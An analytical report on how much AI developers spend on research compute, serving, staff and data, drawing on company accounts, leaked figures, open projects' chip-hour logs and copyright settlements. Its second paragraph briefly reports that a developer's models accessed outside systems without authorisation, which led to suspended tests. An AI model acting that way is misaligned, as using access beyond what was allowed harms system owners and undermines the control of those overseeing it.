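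Financial Express reports that Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included one large item related to data, the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright case that authors brought over books the company had obtained for training. The settlement is arguably a data cost, because Anthropic paid it over how it had acquired training material. But the payment was for past conduct, so an analyst estimating the cost of gathering data for the next model should leave it out.

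Some safety decisions cost developers money but don't appear in their accounts as safety spending. A delay, for example, can postpone revenue and leave chips doing less valuable work. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. The company also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models accessed outside systems without authorisation.

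Enforcement can reduce revenue as well. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Catching these customers sooner would have cost Anthropic some of that revenue, although a breach of commercial terms is not necessarily dangerous.

### Reconstructing OpenAI's 2024 spending

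OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. According to press reports on the documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on compute for serving its models. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, "amortized" over multiple years.

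The last figure needs adjusting because it includes only the part of the spending charged to one year. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, so a $1 billion charge corresponds to $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two and got $5 billion of research compute. If the cost were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

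Epoch AI checked these amounts against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Serving costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about half, which is plausible for such a business. However, the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. They presumably also left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the $1.8 billion would cover only part of the compute used to serve OpenAI's models.

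The next step was to estimate the cost of the final training runs. Developers spend money on a model some time before they release it, so Epoch AI matched spending in 2024 with models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the end of the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it used the formula:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimated that between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. These ranges give a total cost between $130 million and $1.19 billion, though the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. The estimate of the number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

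For most other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted it into a dollar cost. It assumed between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o, which would cost $22 million to $112 million at 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it assumed the extra training took 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute.

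The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or roughly 10 percent of research compute. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of one cluster and how long OpenAI used it. The conclusion that final runs took a minority of research compute is safer than the 10 percent figure, because even if GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.19 billion, it would have taken only 24 percent of the $5 billion spent on research compute.

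### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI took revenue, staff costs and both kinds of compute from their prospectuses, and treated the rest as other spending. For Anthropic in 2025, it had only press reports, which put training at $4.1 billion and gross margin at 40 percent. Epoch AI counted the training figure as research compute. On revenue of $4.5 billion, the margin implies a serving cost of $2.7 billion.

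The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and with Anthropic's later accounts.

| Company and period | Main evidence | Research compute ($ million) | Serving compute ($ million) | Staff and other ($ million) | Serving share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Leaked investor documents | 5,000 | 1,800 | No estimate | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Leaked projections | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 40% |
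| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Prospectus | At least 5,930, including internal usage | At most 2,380 for paying customers | About 8,030 | At most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Prospectus | 142 | 38 | 134 | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Prospectus | 183 | 9 | 120 | 5% |

Every company used more compute for research than for serving, from one and a half times as much at Anthropic in 2025 to twenty times as much at Z.ai. Staff cost $48 million at MiniMax (15 percent of its expenses) and $72 million at Z.ai (23 percent).

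Epoch AI's summary, *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, reports that compute cost each of the three companies more than everything else combined. Compute's share of spending was 57 percent for MiniMax, 62 percent for Z.ai and 70 percent for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI's own data show expenses of about six times revenue at MiniMax and nearly twelve times at Z.ai, which does not match the summary's figure of two to three times for all three companies.

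Both Chinese companies had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could repeat their calculation for final training runs. They again matched spending with models released a quarter later. Many of the inputs were ranges, so they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew one chip price and one level of utilisation and applied them to all the models. An error in the assumed price therefore shifts the estimate for every model in the same direction and does not average out.

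| Company | Period of spending | Research compute ($ million) | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends on its video model Hailuo 02, but the company published too little about the model to estimate its compute well. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. This understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

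Epoch AI's table puts MiniMax's spending on research compute at $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for twelve months that include the same nine. Both figures can be right only if the sources define the spending differently. If the twelve-month total was higher than $141 million, final runs took less than 22.6 percent of it. For Z.ai, the two sources together imply spending of only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the next six months. Such a jump is possible, but it is a reason to check the periods before relying on the percentages.

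Another reason Z.ai's share may be too high is that its research compute figure covers fees to outside providers but not the cost of equipment the company owned or leased. Including that cost would raise the total and make the final runs a smaller share of it.

Denain and Wu used the shares to test their idea that rivals can copy what the leaders have learned. If they can, a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments and use more of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) through more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and the problems with the Hailuo estimate and the MiniMax total weaken the one case that supports their idea.

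### Checking a leaked estimate against the accounts

Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Epoch AI started with a December 2025 report of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections, which were revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). It added the loss to the revenue to get total expenses of $9.7 billion.

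The accounts show revenue of $4.585 billion and an operating loss of $8.060 billion, according to Financial Express, and CNA gives the same amounts rounded. Adding the two gives expenses of $12.65 billion. The estimate based on the leaked figures was therefore $2.95 billion, or 23 percent, too low.

Revenue explains almost none of the gap, because the projection was only $85 million short. The *Bartz* settlement would explain about half of it if the projection excluded the settlement. Companies often exclude one-off items, but it is unclear from the press reports whether this projection did. Depreciation and amortisation count towards an operating loss but not towards EBITDA. Their effect in 2025 was probably modest, since Anthropic rented much of its capacity and cloud fees are not depreciation.

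Stock pay may account for some of the rest. A strict EBITDA figure counts stock pay as an expense, but many companies quote an adjusted version that leaves it out. Epoch AI says its breakdown includes non-cash expenses such as stock pay, but for Anthropic it was limited to what the leaked figure included. TechRadar puts total personnel cost at $489 million in the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that level would total about $2 billion, including cash pay, so stock pay alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

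The estimate was more accurate for compute. Epoch AI's figures for research and serving add up to $6.8 billion for 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, which puts the first nine months of 2025 at about $4.4 billion. Spending was about $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If fourth-quarter spending was between those two amounts, Anthropic spent between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion on compute in 2025, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure.

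Its division of that compute is harder to test. If serving cost $2.7 billion for the year, about $1.7 billion of that fell in the second half, when revenue was $3.4 billion, which implies a margin of about 51 percent. That is plausible, since the margin was 12 percent in the previous half-year and 85 percent in the next. The $4.1 billion for research can't be checked in this way.

Most of the error was therefore probably outside compute, in the $2.9 billion that Epoch AI assigned to staff and everything else. If total expenses are $12.65 billion, the $6.8 billion of compute is 54 percent of them instead of 70 percent. The range of $6.4 to $7.8 billion gives 51 to 62 percent, so compute is still more than half of expenses. Research compute falls from 42 percent of expenses to 32 percent.

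This test is a reason to treat the OpenAI estimate, which comes from a similar kind of source, as better evidence on compute than on total spending. But a single test of one company can't establish how accurate leaked figures are in general. Epoch AI left OpenAI out of its comparison of total costs because the reports on OpenAI's finances were less clear.

### Which companies have published accounts since

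Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). US-listed companies must publish quarterly results, so outsiders will now be able to follow Anthropic's compute bill and cost of revenue. The compute bill is likely to grow quickly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the company's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due within twelve months of September. Four quarters of compute at the third-quarter rate would cost $39.5 billion.

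SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has been a public company since June. In October it reported its first profit since listing, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business. That profit is a poor guide to the cost of developing models, because SpaceXAI also sells computing capacity to others. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. To compare the two developers, an analyst would have to separate the chips SpaceXAI rents out from those it uses for its own models.

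OpenAI has submitted a prospectus confidentially but has not published it, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company has postponed its listing until 2027. Until the prospectus is public, estimates of how OpenAI divides its compute will still rest mainly on the leaked figures for 2024.

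## Stage-by-stage records of building single models

Company accounts can show that most compute goes to research, but not how that compute is split between experiments and the model that results from them. A few developers of openly released models publish the chip-hours used at each stage of building a model. The most complete of these records covers Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

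### The 8.3 million chip-hours behind Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes out its reasoning. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the whole Olmo 3 family. They divided the hours between final runs and "development", which covers failed runs, trials of training settings and data mixtures, and other experiments.

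Each percentage below is an entry's chip-hours divided by the total of 8,335,040. Development in pre-training, for example, used 2,789,689 chip-hours, or 33.5 percent.

| Stage | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Final runs (% of total) | Development (% of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 15.4 | 33.5 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 0.7 | 29.0 |
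| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | under 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 17.8 | 82.2 |

Mid-training is a shorter round of training on selected material, such as mathematics and code, and here it includes long documents. The last three stages, which make up post-training, are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards.

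Mid-training used 39 hours of development for each hour of final training, and post-training used 12. The post-training ratio is near the bottom of the range in Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, which says that developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Pre-training needed only about two hours of development per final hour because its final runs are large. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high total to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data choices to test.

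The Allen Institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a much lower cost for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

56 × 24 × 1,024 = 1.38 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour

At the same price, the 8.34 million hours would cost $16.7 million, six times as much. The larger figure includes the smaller models and the work of developing the recipe, which the team did mostly on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

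Pre-training, mid-training and long-document training took about 47 of the 56 days, and post-training took nine. These periods include crashes, repeated runs and at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to unstable hardware. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, took a further 21 days on 224 chips, which aren't included here and would add about $226,000.

The 56-day calculation also includes the cost of all 1,024 chips throughout, although pre-training used only 512 for the first nine and a half days. The other 512 chips account for about $233,000 of the $2.75 million in that period, whether they sat idle or did other work.

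The two Olmo records also appear to differ in what they count as a "final run". For supervised fine-tuning, the team ran four trials with different learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model), each using 256 chips for 36 hours, or 9,216 chip-hours. The technical report includes all four in the model's training time. Morrison and colleagues list only two fine-tuning runs of about 9,000 chip-hours each, which the team merged into one model, so Morrison and colleagues presumably counted the other two as development.

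### How developers log chip-hours

On a shared cluster, a scheduler queues jobs, assigns chips to them and records when each job starts and ends. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a small project on ancient Chinese writing, gives the usual formula:

total chip-hours = sum over all jobs of (chips allocated × hours elapsed)

The main run used two H100s for about 18 hours, or about 36 chip-hours, and five such runs used about 180. Each job counts once, and failed or exploratory jobs belong in their own category. To split the total by stage, someone has to label each job with its stage and purpose. A wrong or missing label puts the job's chip-hours in the wrong category without changing the total.

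Even the elapsed time depends on what is counted. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) reports 5,856 chip-hours for 112 runs, calculated by multiplying the time between training steps by eight chips. This total includes evaluation and saving the model during training, but excludes start-up, test launches and abandoned runs.

Adding up the durations of runs can also count the same chip time more than once. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the durations of ten overlapping runs add up to 105 hours, but all ten ran within about 11 hours. If they shared a single chip, as that paper assumes, they used about 11 chip-hours. A similar error arises when several runs branch from the same partly trained model and the developer counts the shared training again for each branch.

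Power meters provide a second record. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) logged the power drawn by the chips in one server several times a second and scaled it up to all the servers in the run. This gave a lower bound on power use because it left out the rest of the equipment. For Olmo 3, the 2026 study multiplied chip power by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and similar overheads.

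Power meters can detect when chips sit idle during a job, which the scheduler counts as use. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated answers while another used those answers to update the model. The updating chips spent about 75 percent of their time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 watts for the generating chips. For the larger Think model, the updating chips accounted for 29 percent of the chip-hours in the final reinforcement learning run but only 12 percent of the energy.

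The choice of unit matters even more for synthetic data. The Olmo team generated training data on a supercomputer with AMD chips. This took 4.87 million hours, which are not included in the 8.34 million. Adding the two figures would make data generation 37 percent of all hours. But the AMD hours count each half of a two-part chip separately, and each half drew about 200 watts. Data generation used only about a sixth of the total energy, and the final runs used 16 percent.

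### Costs that don't appear in the log

Published totals leave out some compute because it produced no results worth publishing. The experiments reported in *DeepLoop* (2026), a project on models that reuse the same layers, took about 3,700 chip-hours. The team spent another 7,000, about two-thirds of the project's compute, on variants and tests that it didn't report. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine training data, took about 34,000 hours. The whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, took an estimated 51,000, so the reported experiments leave out about one-third of its compute.

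A log organised by job also leaves out the time chips sit idle between jobs, although the owner or tenant still pays for it. Licence fees and payments to data workers are missing too, because they don't pay for chip time.

Chip logs omit staff time, which can be a large expense. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, in roughly three months. The 437,760 chip-hours logged would cost about $876,000 at $2 an hour. Ten people working for those three months at $330,000 a year each, Cottier and colleagues' median for leading laboratories, would cost $825,000. The team size and pay are assumptions, but they show how a chip log might cover only about half of a project's cost.

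The contribution of earlier models is harder to measure, because the experiments behind them reduced the resources needed for later models but belong in the earlier projects' records. Hugging Face advises developers to start from a proven design so that they inherit what others have learned, and it started SmolLM3 from the recipe for its predecessor, SmolLM2. Olmo 3's design likewise largely follows that of OLMo 2.

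### Experiments and a restart in SmolLM3

Unlike the Olmo 3 record, Hugging Face's record reports failures separately from planned experiments. Hugging Face's experiments are mostly "ablations", short training runs that change one thing at a time.

| Work on SmolLM3 | Chips × days × 24 | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 384 × 30 × 24 | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Pre-training ablations | 192 × 15 × 24 | 69,120 | 15.8% |
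| Mid-training ablations | 192 × 10 × 24 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | (384 × 3 + 192 × 4) × 24 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | | 437,760 | 100% |

The team had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens (word fragments) because of an unexpected problem at scale. Training on a trillion tokens at the main run's pace would take close to the three days on 384 chips listed in the table's fourth line. The accompanying text gives 20 days for pre-training ablations, but the table lists 15. With 20 days, the main run's share would fall to 60 percent.

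The 63 percent isn't comparable with Olmo 3's 18 percent, because Hugging Face counted only pre-training and the ablations for it. It left out post-training, which took 21 percent of Olmo 3's hours. In pre-training alone, Olmo 3's final runs took 31.5 percent of the hours.

The 2025 study of earlier OLMo models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, also concentrated on pre-training. It recorded 813 development runs, which used 459 megawatt-hours. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development took about a third of the combined energy. The 2026 study cites this result as about 50 percent of total compute, but the 2025 abstract gives development as about 50 percent of training, which is a third of the two combined.

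Development took a larger share of that earlier project when measured in chip-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million, or 41 percent) because the chips used for development drew less power on average. The final total also includes 84 megawatt-hours for models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development would raise its share of energy from 33 to 40 percent. Development's share grew between the two projects, and the fairest comparison is between 41 percent and the 68.5 percent for Olmo 3's pre-training. Most of the remaining rise to 82 percent comes from adding mid-training and post-training.

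### How much compute goes to evaluation

The records for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 do not list evaluation separately. The Olmo technical report gives rough timings for one stage, which took 36 hours of fine-tuning and then about 12 hours of evaluation, merging and confirming the result. Evaluation therefore took at most about a quarter of that stage's elapsed time. The report also says that evaluation uses a larger proportion of compute in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

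Three small research projects from 2026 give figures for evaluation, though each counted it differently:

- *The Bicameral Model* (2026), on linking two language models, lists 500 of about 26,000 chip-hours under evaluation, or 2 percent. Some further evaluation is included in a line that combines it with training.
- For *LinMix*, the listed training runs add up to about 31,700 hours of the 34,000 reported. The remaining 2,300, or 7 percent, are mostly evaluation.
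- *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) records 77.5 hours for its final evaluation campaign and 277.7 hours for three stages of training, which would make evaluation 22 percent of the sum. But the paper doesn't add them, because the evaluation hours include loading and data handling, while the training hours leave out earlier stages.

These projects mainly tested whether a research idea worked. A company's tests for dangerous abilities would be an additional cost, which can't be estimated from the three percentages.

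### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of a narrow cost figure is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at $5.576 million:

(2,664,000 for pre-training + 119,000 for longer texts + 5,000 for post-training) × $2 = $5.576 million

The hours are on Nvidia H800 chips, and the $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the cluster.

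Others often repeated the number without mentioning these exclusions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic disciplines use language models, gives $5.6 million as the estimated cost of training and compares it with estimates of $50 to $100 million for GPT-4. Such a comparison may be informative about the efficiency of the two training runs, but a competitor couldn't use it to work out the cost of developing a similar model from the start.

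The same review describes R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek introduced in January 2025, as matching OpenAI's o1 at significantly lower training cost. The $5.576 million figure for V3 doesn't settle that claim, because it covers only V3's official training and not the additional training for R1. R1 was built on V3, so its full cost would include the work on V3, the additional training, and the experiments behind both models.

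*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some critics doubted DeepSeek's number was true. It compares V3's 2.8 million GPU hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had better chips and got comparable or worse results, and the paper treats the gap as evidence that DeepSeek's algorithms were better.

An independent calculation supports DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas that estimate training compute from a model's size and data, and predicted about 2.5 million hours. Its dollar estimate was lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing. DeepSeek's numbers are also consistent, since 2,048 chips would take about 57 days to supply 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible for what it covers, but it was a mistake to read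 it as the whole cost of development.

How much that mistake matters depends on how many experiments DeepSeek ran, which can't be determined from the figure. The total would be $8.8 million if the official run made up 63 percent of it, as in the SmolLM3 record, and about $31 million if the run made up 18 percent, as for Olmo 3. These totals aren't estimates of DeepSeek's actual spending, and they still leave out staff and data.

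Developers still publish stage-by-stage figures. The *EngGPT2* paper (2026) reports that the open model's "full training pipeline" took about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000, with 93 percent of the hours in pre-training and under 2 percent in post-training. The breakdown has no line for experiments or failed runs.

### From open projects to the largest companies

Morrison and colleagues argue that their result holds well beyond the Allen Institute. They note that 82.2 percent of Olmo 3's compute went to work other than final runs, which is within the 77 to 90 percent that Denain and Wu estimated for companies' research compute. The agreement is encouraging because one study used chip logs and the other mostly financial documents. But a company's research compute also covers models it never releases and work towards later generations, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

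They also suggest, incorrectly, that development's share would be even larger if measured in arithmetic operations. It would be smaller, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Scale is a bigger obstacle to applying the percentage elsewhere. At $2 an hour, Olmo 3's chip-hours cost about one three-hundredth of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If a developer took the finished Olmo 3 recipe and made the final pre-training runs ten times as large, without new experiments, chip-hours for all final runs would rise from 1.49 to 13.05 million, and development would fall from 82 to 34 percent of the total. Large companies do run new experiments as they scale up, and they have more staff and more ideas to test. Projects of Olmo 3's size can't show whether those companies' experiments grow faster or slower than their final runs.

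The open records are better evidence on how the costs arise. Large companies probably also spend many hours on trial runs for each hour of the final post-training run, and their reinforcement learning probably leaves some chips waiting, because both follow from how the work is done. The records contain very little information about how resources are divided between research and serving customers. The Allen Institute didn't deploy the models in the 2025 study, so it simulated the cost of serving them, and none of these records has an entry for monitoring a model in use.

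## Studies of what data and human labelling cost

Chip records leave out most of what developers pay people for data, and company accounts spread those payments over several lines. Researchers therefore use other evidence, such as the revenue of companies that sell data, reported prices, a court settlement, and estimates of what it would cost to write the training text from scratch. Their figures range from a small fraction of one company's compute bill to thousands of times the cost of a training run, largely because they measure different things.

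### Four kinds of data cost

| Kind of data | What the developer pays for | Where the cost usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed or purchased material | Copies of text, images or recordings, or the right to use them | Research expenses, or an asset that the company writes off over the licence period |
| Collection and cleaning | Engineers, storage, and computing for downloads and filters | Staff cost and compute |
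| Human labelling and expert demonstrations | The time of people who judge answers or show how to do a task | Outside services if a supplier hires them, staff cost if the developer does |
| Material generated by models | Chip time to write, rewrite and check text | Compute, or software fees if another company's model writes it |

When a developer replaces its labellers with a model, its spending on data moves from outside services to compute. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's research and development costs as mostly compute. The cost of generating text with Claude to train later models would be included in that compute spending and not listed separately as data.

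According to *We aren't running out of training data*, an older Interconnects newsletter post, big companies would spend $10 million or more on running models to create a dataset, while open-source developers spent about $10. Some open developers, including the Olmo 3 team, have since spent far more than $10.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on Hugging Face, argues that open projects should use about 80 percent of their compute to select, rewrite and generate data. It cites efficiency gains of six to nine times, which presumably means that an hour of training on improved data does the work of six to nine hours on ordinary data. A developer with 100 chip-hours could then use 80 on data and get as much from the remaining 20 as from 120 to 180 hours of ordinary training. That is better than using all 100 hours for ordinary training, but 80 percent is not necessarily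 the best share. If 30 hours of data work gave the same gain, the developer would do better to use the other 70 for training. A company that followed the post's advice would use most of its compute on data, but its accounts would still show all of it as compute.

Developers can also buy generated data by paying to use a competitor's model. Mint infers that the customers Anthropic found breaking its terms probably include other AI companies training on Claude's answers. Such a payment is customer revenue for Anthropic and a data cost for the buyer, who may well record it as a software subscription.

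### What it would cost to write the training text

Developers have paid little or nothing for most of the text that their models learn from. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write it from scratch. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour:

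cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

At these rates, a trillion words would take about 556 million hours to write and cost $2.1 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions are deliberately cautious. They value a novel at only $150, which corresponds to about 70,000 words written in 39 hours, with no time for research or revision. Even at that rate, the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For DeepSeek-V3, their figure is about 6,000 times. DeepSeek puts the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, so the text would have cost about $33 billion, more than six times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

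The ratios are proportional to the assumed wage, so at $45 an hour each would be nearly 12 times as high. For a model at the bottom of the range, the text would cost less than the final training run only if the wage were below 39 cents an hour. Assuming a different wage is therefore unlikely to change the conclusion that the text would cost more than the training run.

The result depends more on what the cost of the text is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share were typical, the text would cost 1 to 100 times as much as research compute, depending on the model. Developers also reuse much of the same text, so a company that paid once for a dataset and trained ten models on it could assign a tenth of the cost to each.

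One objection is that replacement cost differs from market price. Someone who has already written a book can sell a copy without writing it again, and may accept far less than the book cost to write. A developer facing a bill for billions of dollars would also buy less text. The estimate is therefore a poor forecast of what developers would pay if the law required them to license everything. Kandpal and Raffel can reply that they are arguing about what developers should pay, and that they have valued the labour at a very low wage. This is a fair defence of their ethical claim, but it gives less support to their description of the sum as a "significant financial liability", since a company has a liability in the accounting sense only if it owes somebody money.

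Another objection is that most of the text was not written for hire. People posted on forums for their own reasons, and newspapers and universities had already paid many of the professional writers. On this view, developers are using a by-product and owe no wage. A defender of the study could answer that writers paid for one use may still be owed for another, just as a musician paid for a recording can earn royalties when an advertiser uses it. Which side is right depends on what people think writers are entitled to, which a cost estimate doesn't measure.

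### The $1.5 billion book settlement

Developers and publishers often keep the terms of their licences private, but the amount of Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* is public. The company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, according to *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The payment per book is 20 times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for a novel.

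The $3,000 does not buy permission to train on a book. In June 2025 the judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy books, scan them and train on the scans, because this was fair use, an exception to copyright. He rejected that defence for the more than seven million copies that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, so the company faced a trial in which damages could have reached tens of billions of dollars. Mezha's *Anthropic погодилася виплатити письменникам $1,5 млрд у справі про порушення авторських прав* reports that the settlement covers only conduct before 25 August 2025, requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and gives it no right to use the works in future training.

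Assuming that buying and scanning a book costs $30, acquiring the same 500,000 books lawfully would have cost $15 million, or 1 percent of the $1.5 billion settlement. The $15 million is the relevant figure for a competitor planning to gather a similar collection, and the $1.5 billion is the relevant one for an investor who wants to know what Anthropic's choices about data have cost its shareholders.

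The settlement also distorts comparisons between years. *Anthropic's IPO filings*, from Reuters, puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The settlement made up 12 percent of operating expenses. Leaving it out raises compute's share from 58 to 66 percent, even though the company's use of its chips is the same either way.

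Anthropic recorded the settlement as an expense before it had paid most of the money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a court status report, adds that the company paid $450 million on 19 August 2026 and must pay the same amount again by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it raises enough money. A single data cost can therefore be counted in the years when the company copied the books, the year when it recorded the expense, or the years when it paid.

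More such costs may follow. Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and sued separately, and music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers have brought their own claims. Reddit is suing Anthropic over its use of Reddit's data, and a court has narrowed that case to breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Anthropic disputes the unresolved claims and has not said what they might cost in total.

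### What developers pay for expert work

Evidence about paid data work comes from leaked documents, job advertisements, anonymous sources and statements by the companies that sell the work. Some of this evidence is more reliable than the rest.

The best-documented seller is Mercor, a US company that recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to produce training data and assess models. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers. In February 2026 Business Insider reported that the company was paying them more than $1.5 million a day and that experts earned up to $100 an hour, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Dividing the daily payments by the number of weekly workers gives about $50 per person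 per day, so most of these people either work few hours or earn well below the top rate.

The Information, a technology news site, obtained a financial document with more detail. A Chinese summary, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91 percent, or $559 million, from AI model developers. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $2.3 million a day. This is compatible with Business Insider's earlier figure because the company was growing quickly, and by June its monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

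Mercor's reported revenue covers both training data and evaluation, without separating them, so only part of it is data cost. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because professionals may be writing questions, ideal answers and marking criteria for either.

Demand has also moved towards training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a model practises tasks and an automatic check scores the result. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs them. The purchase price of an environment covers the work of the experts who devise its tasks and the engineers who build its software, but the developer pays separately for compute every time a model practises in it.

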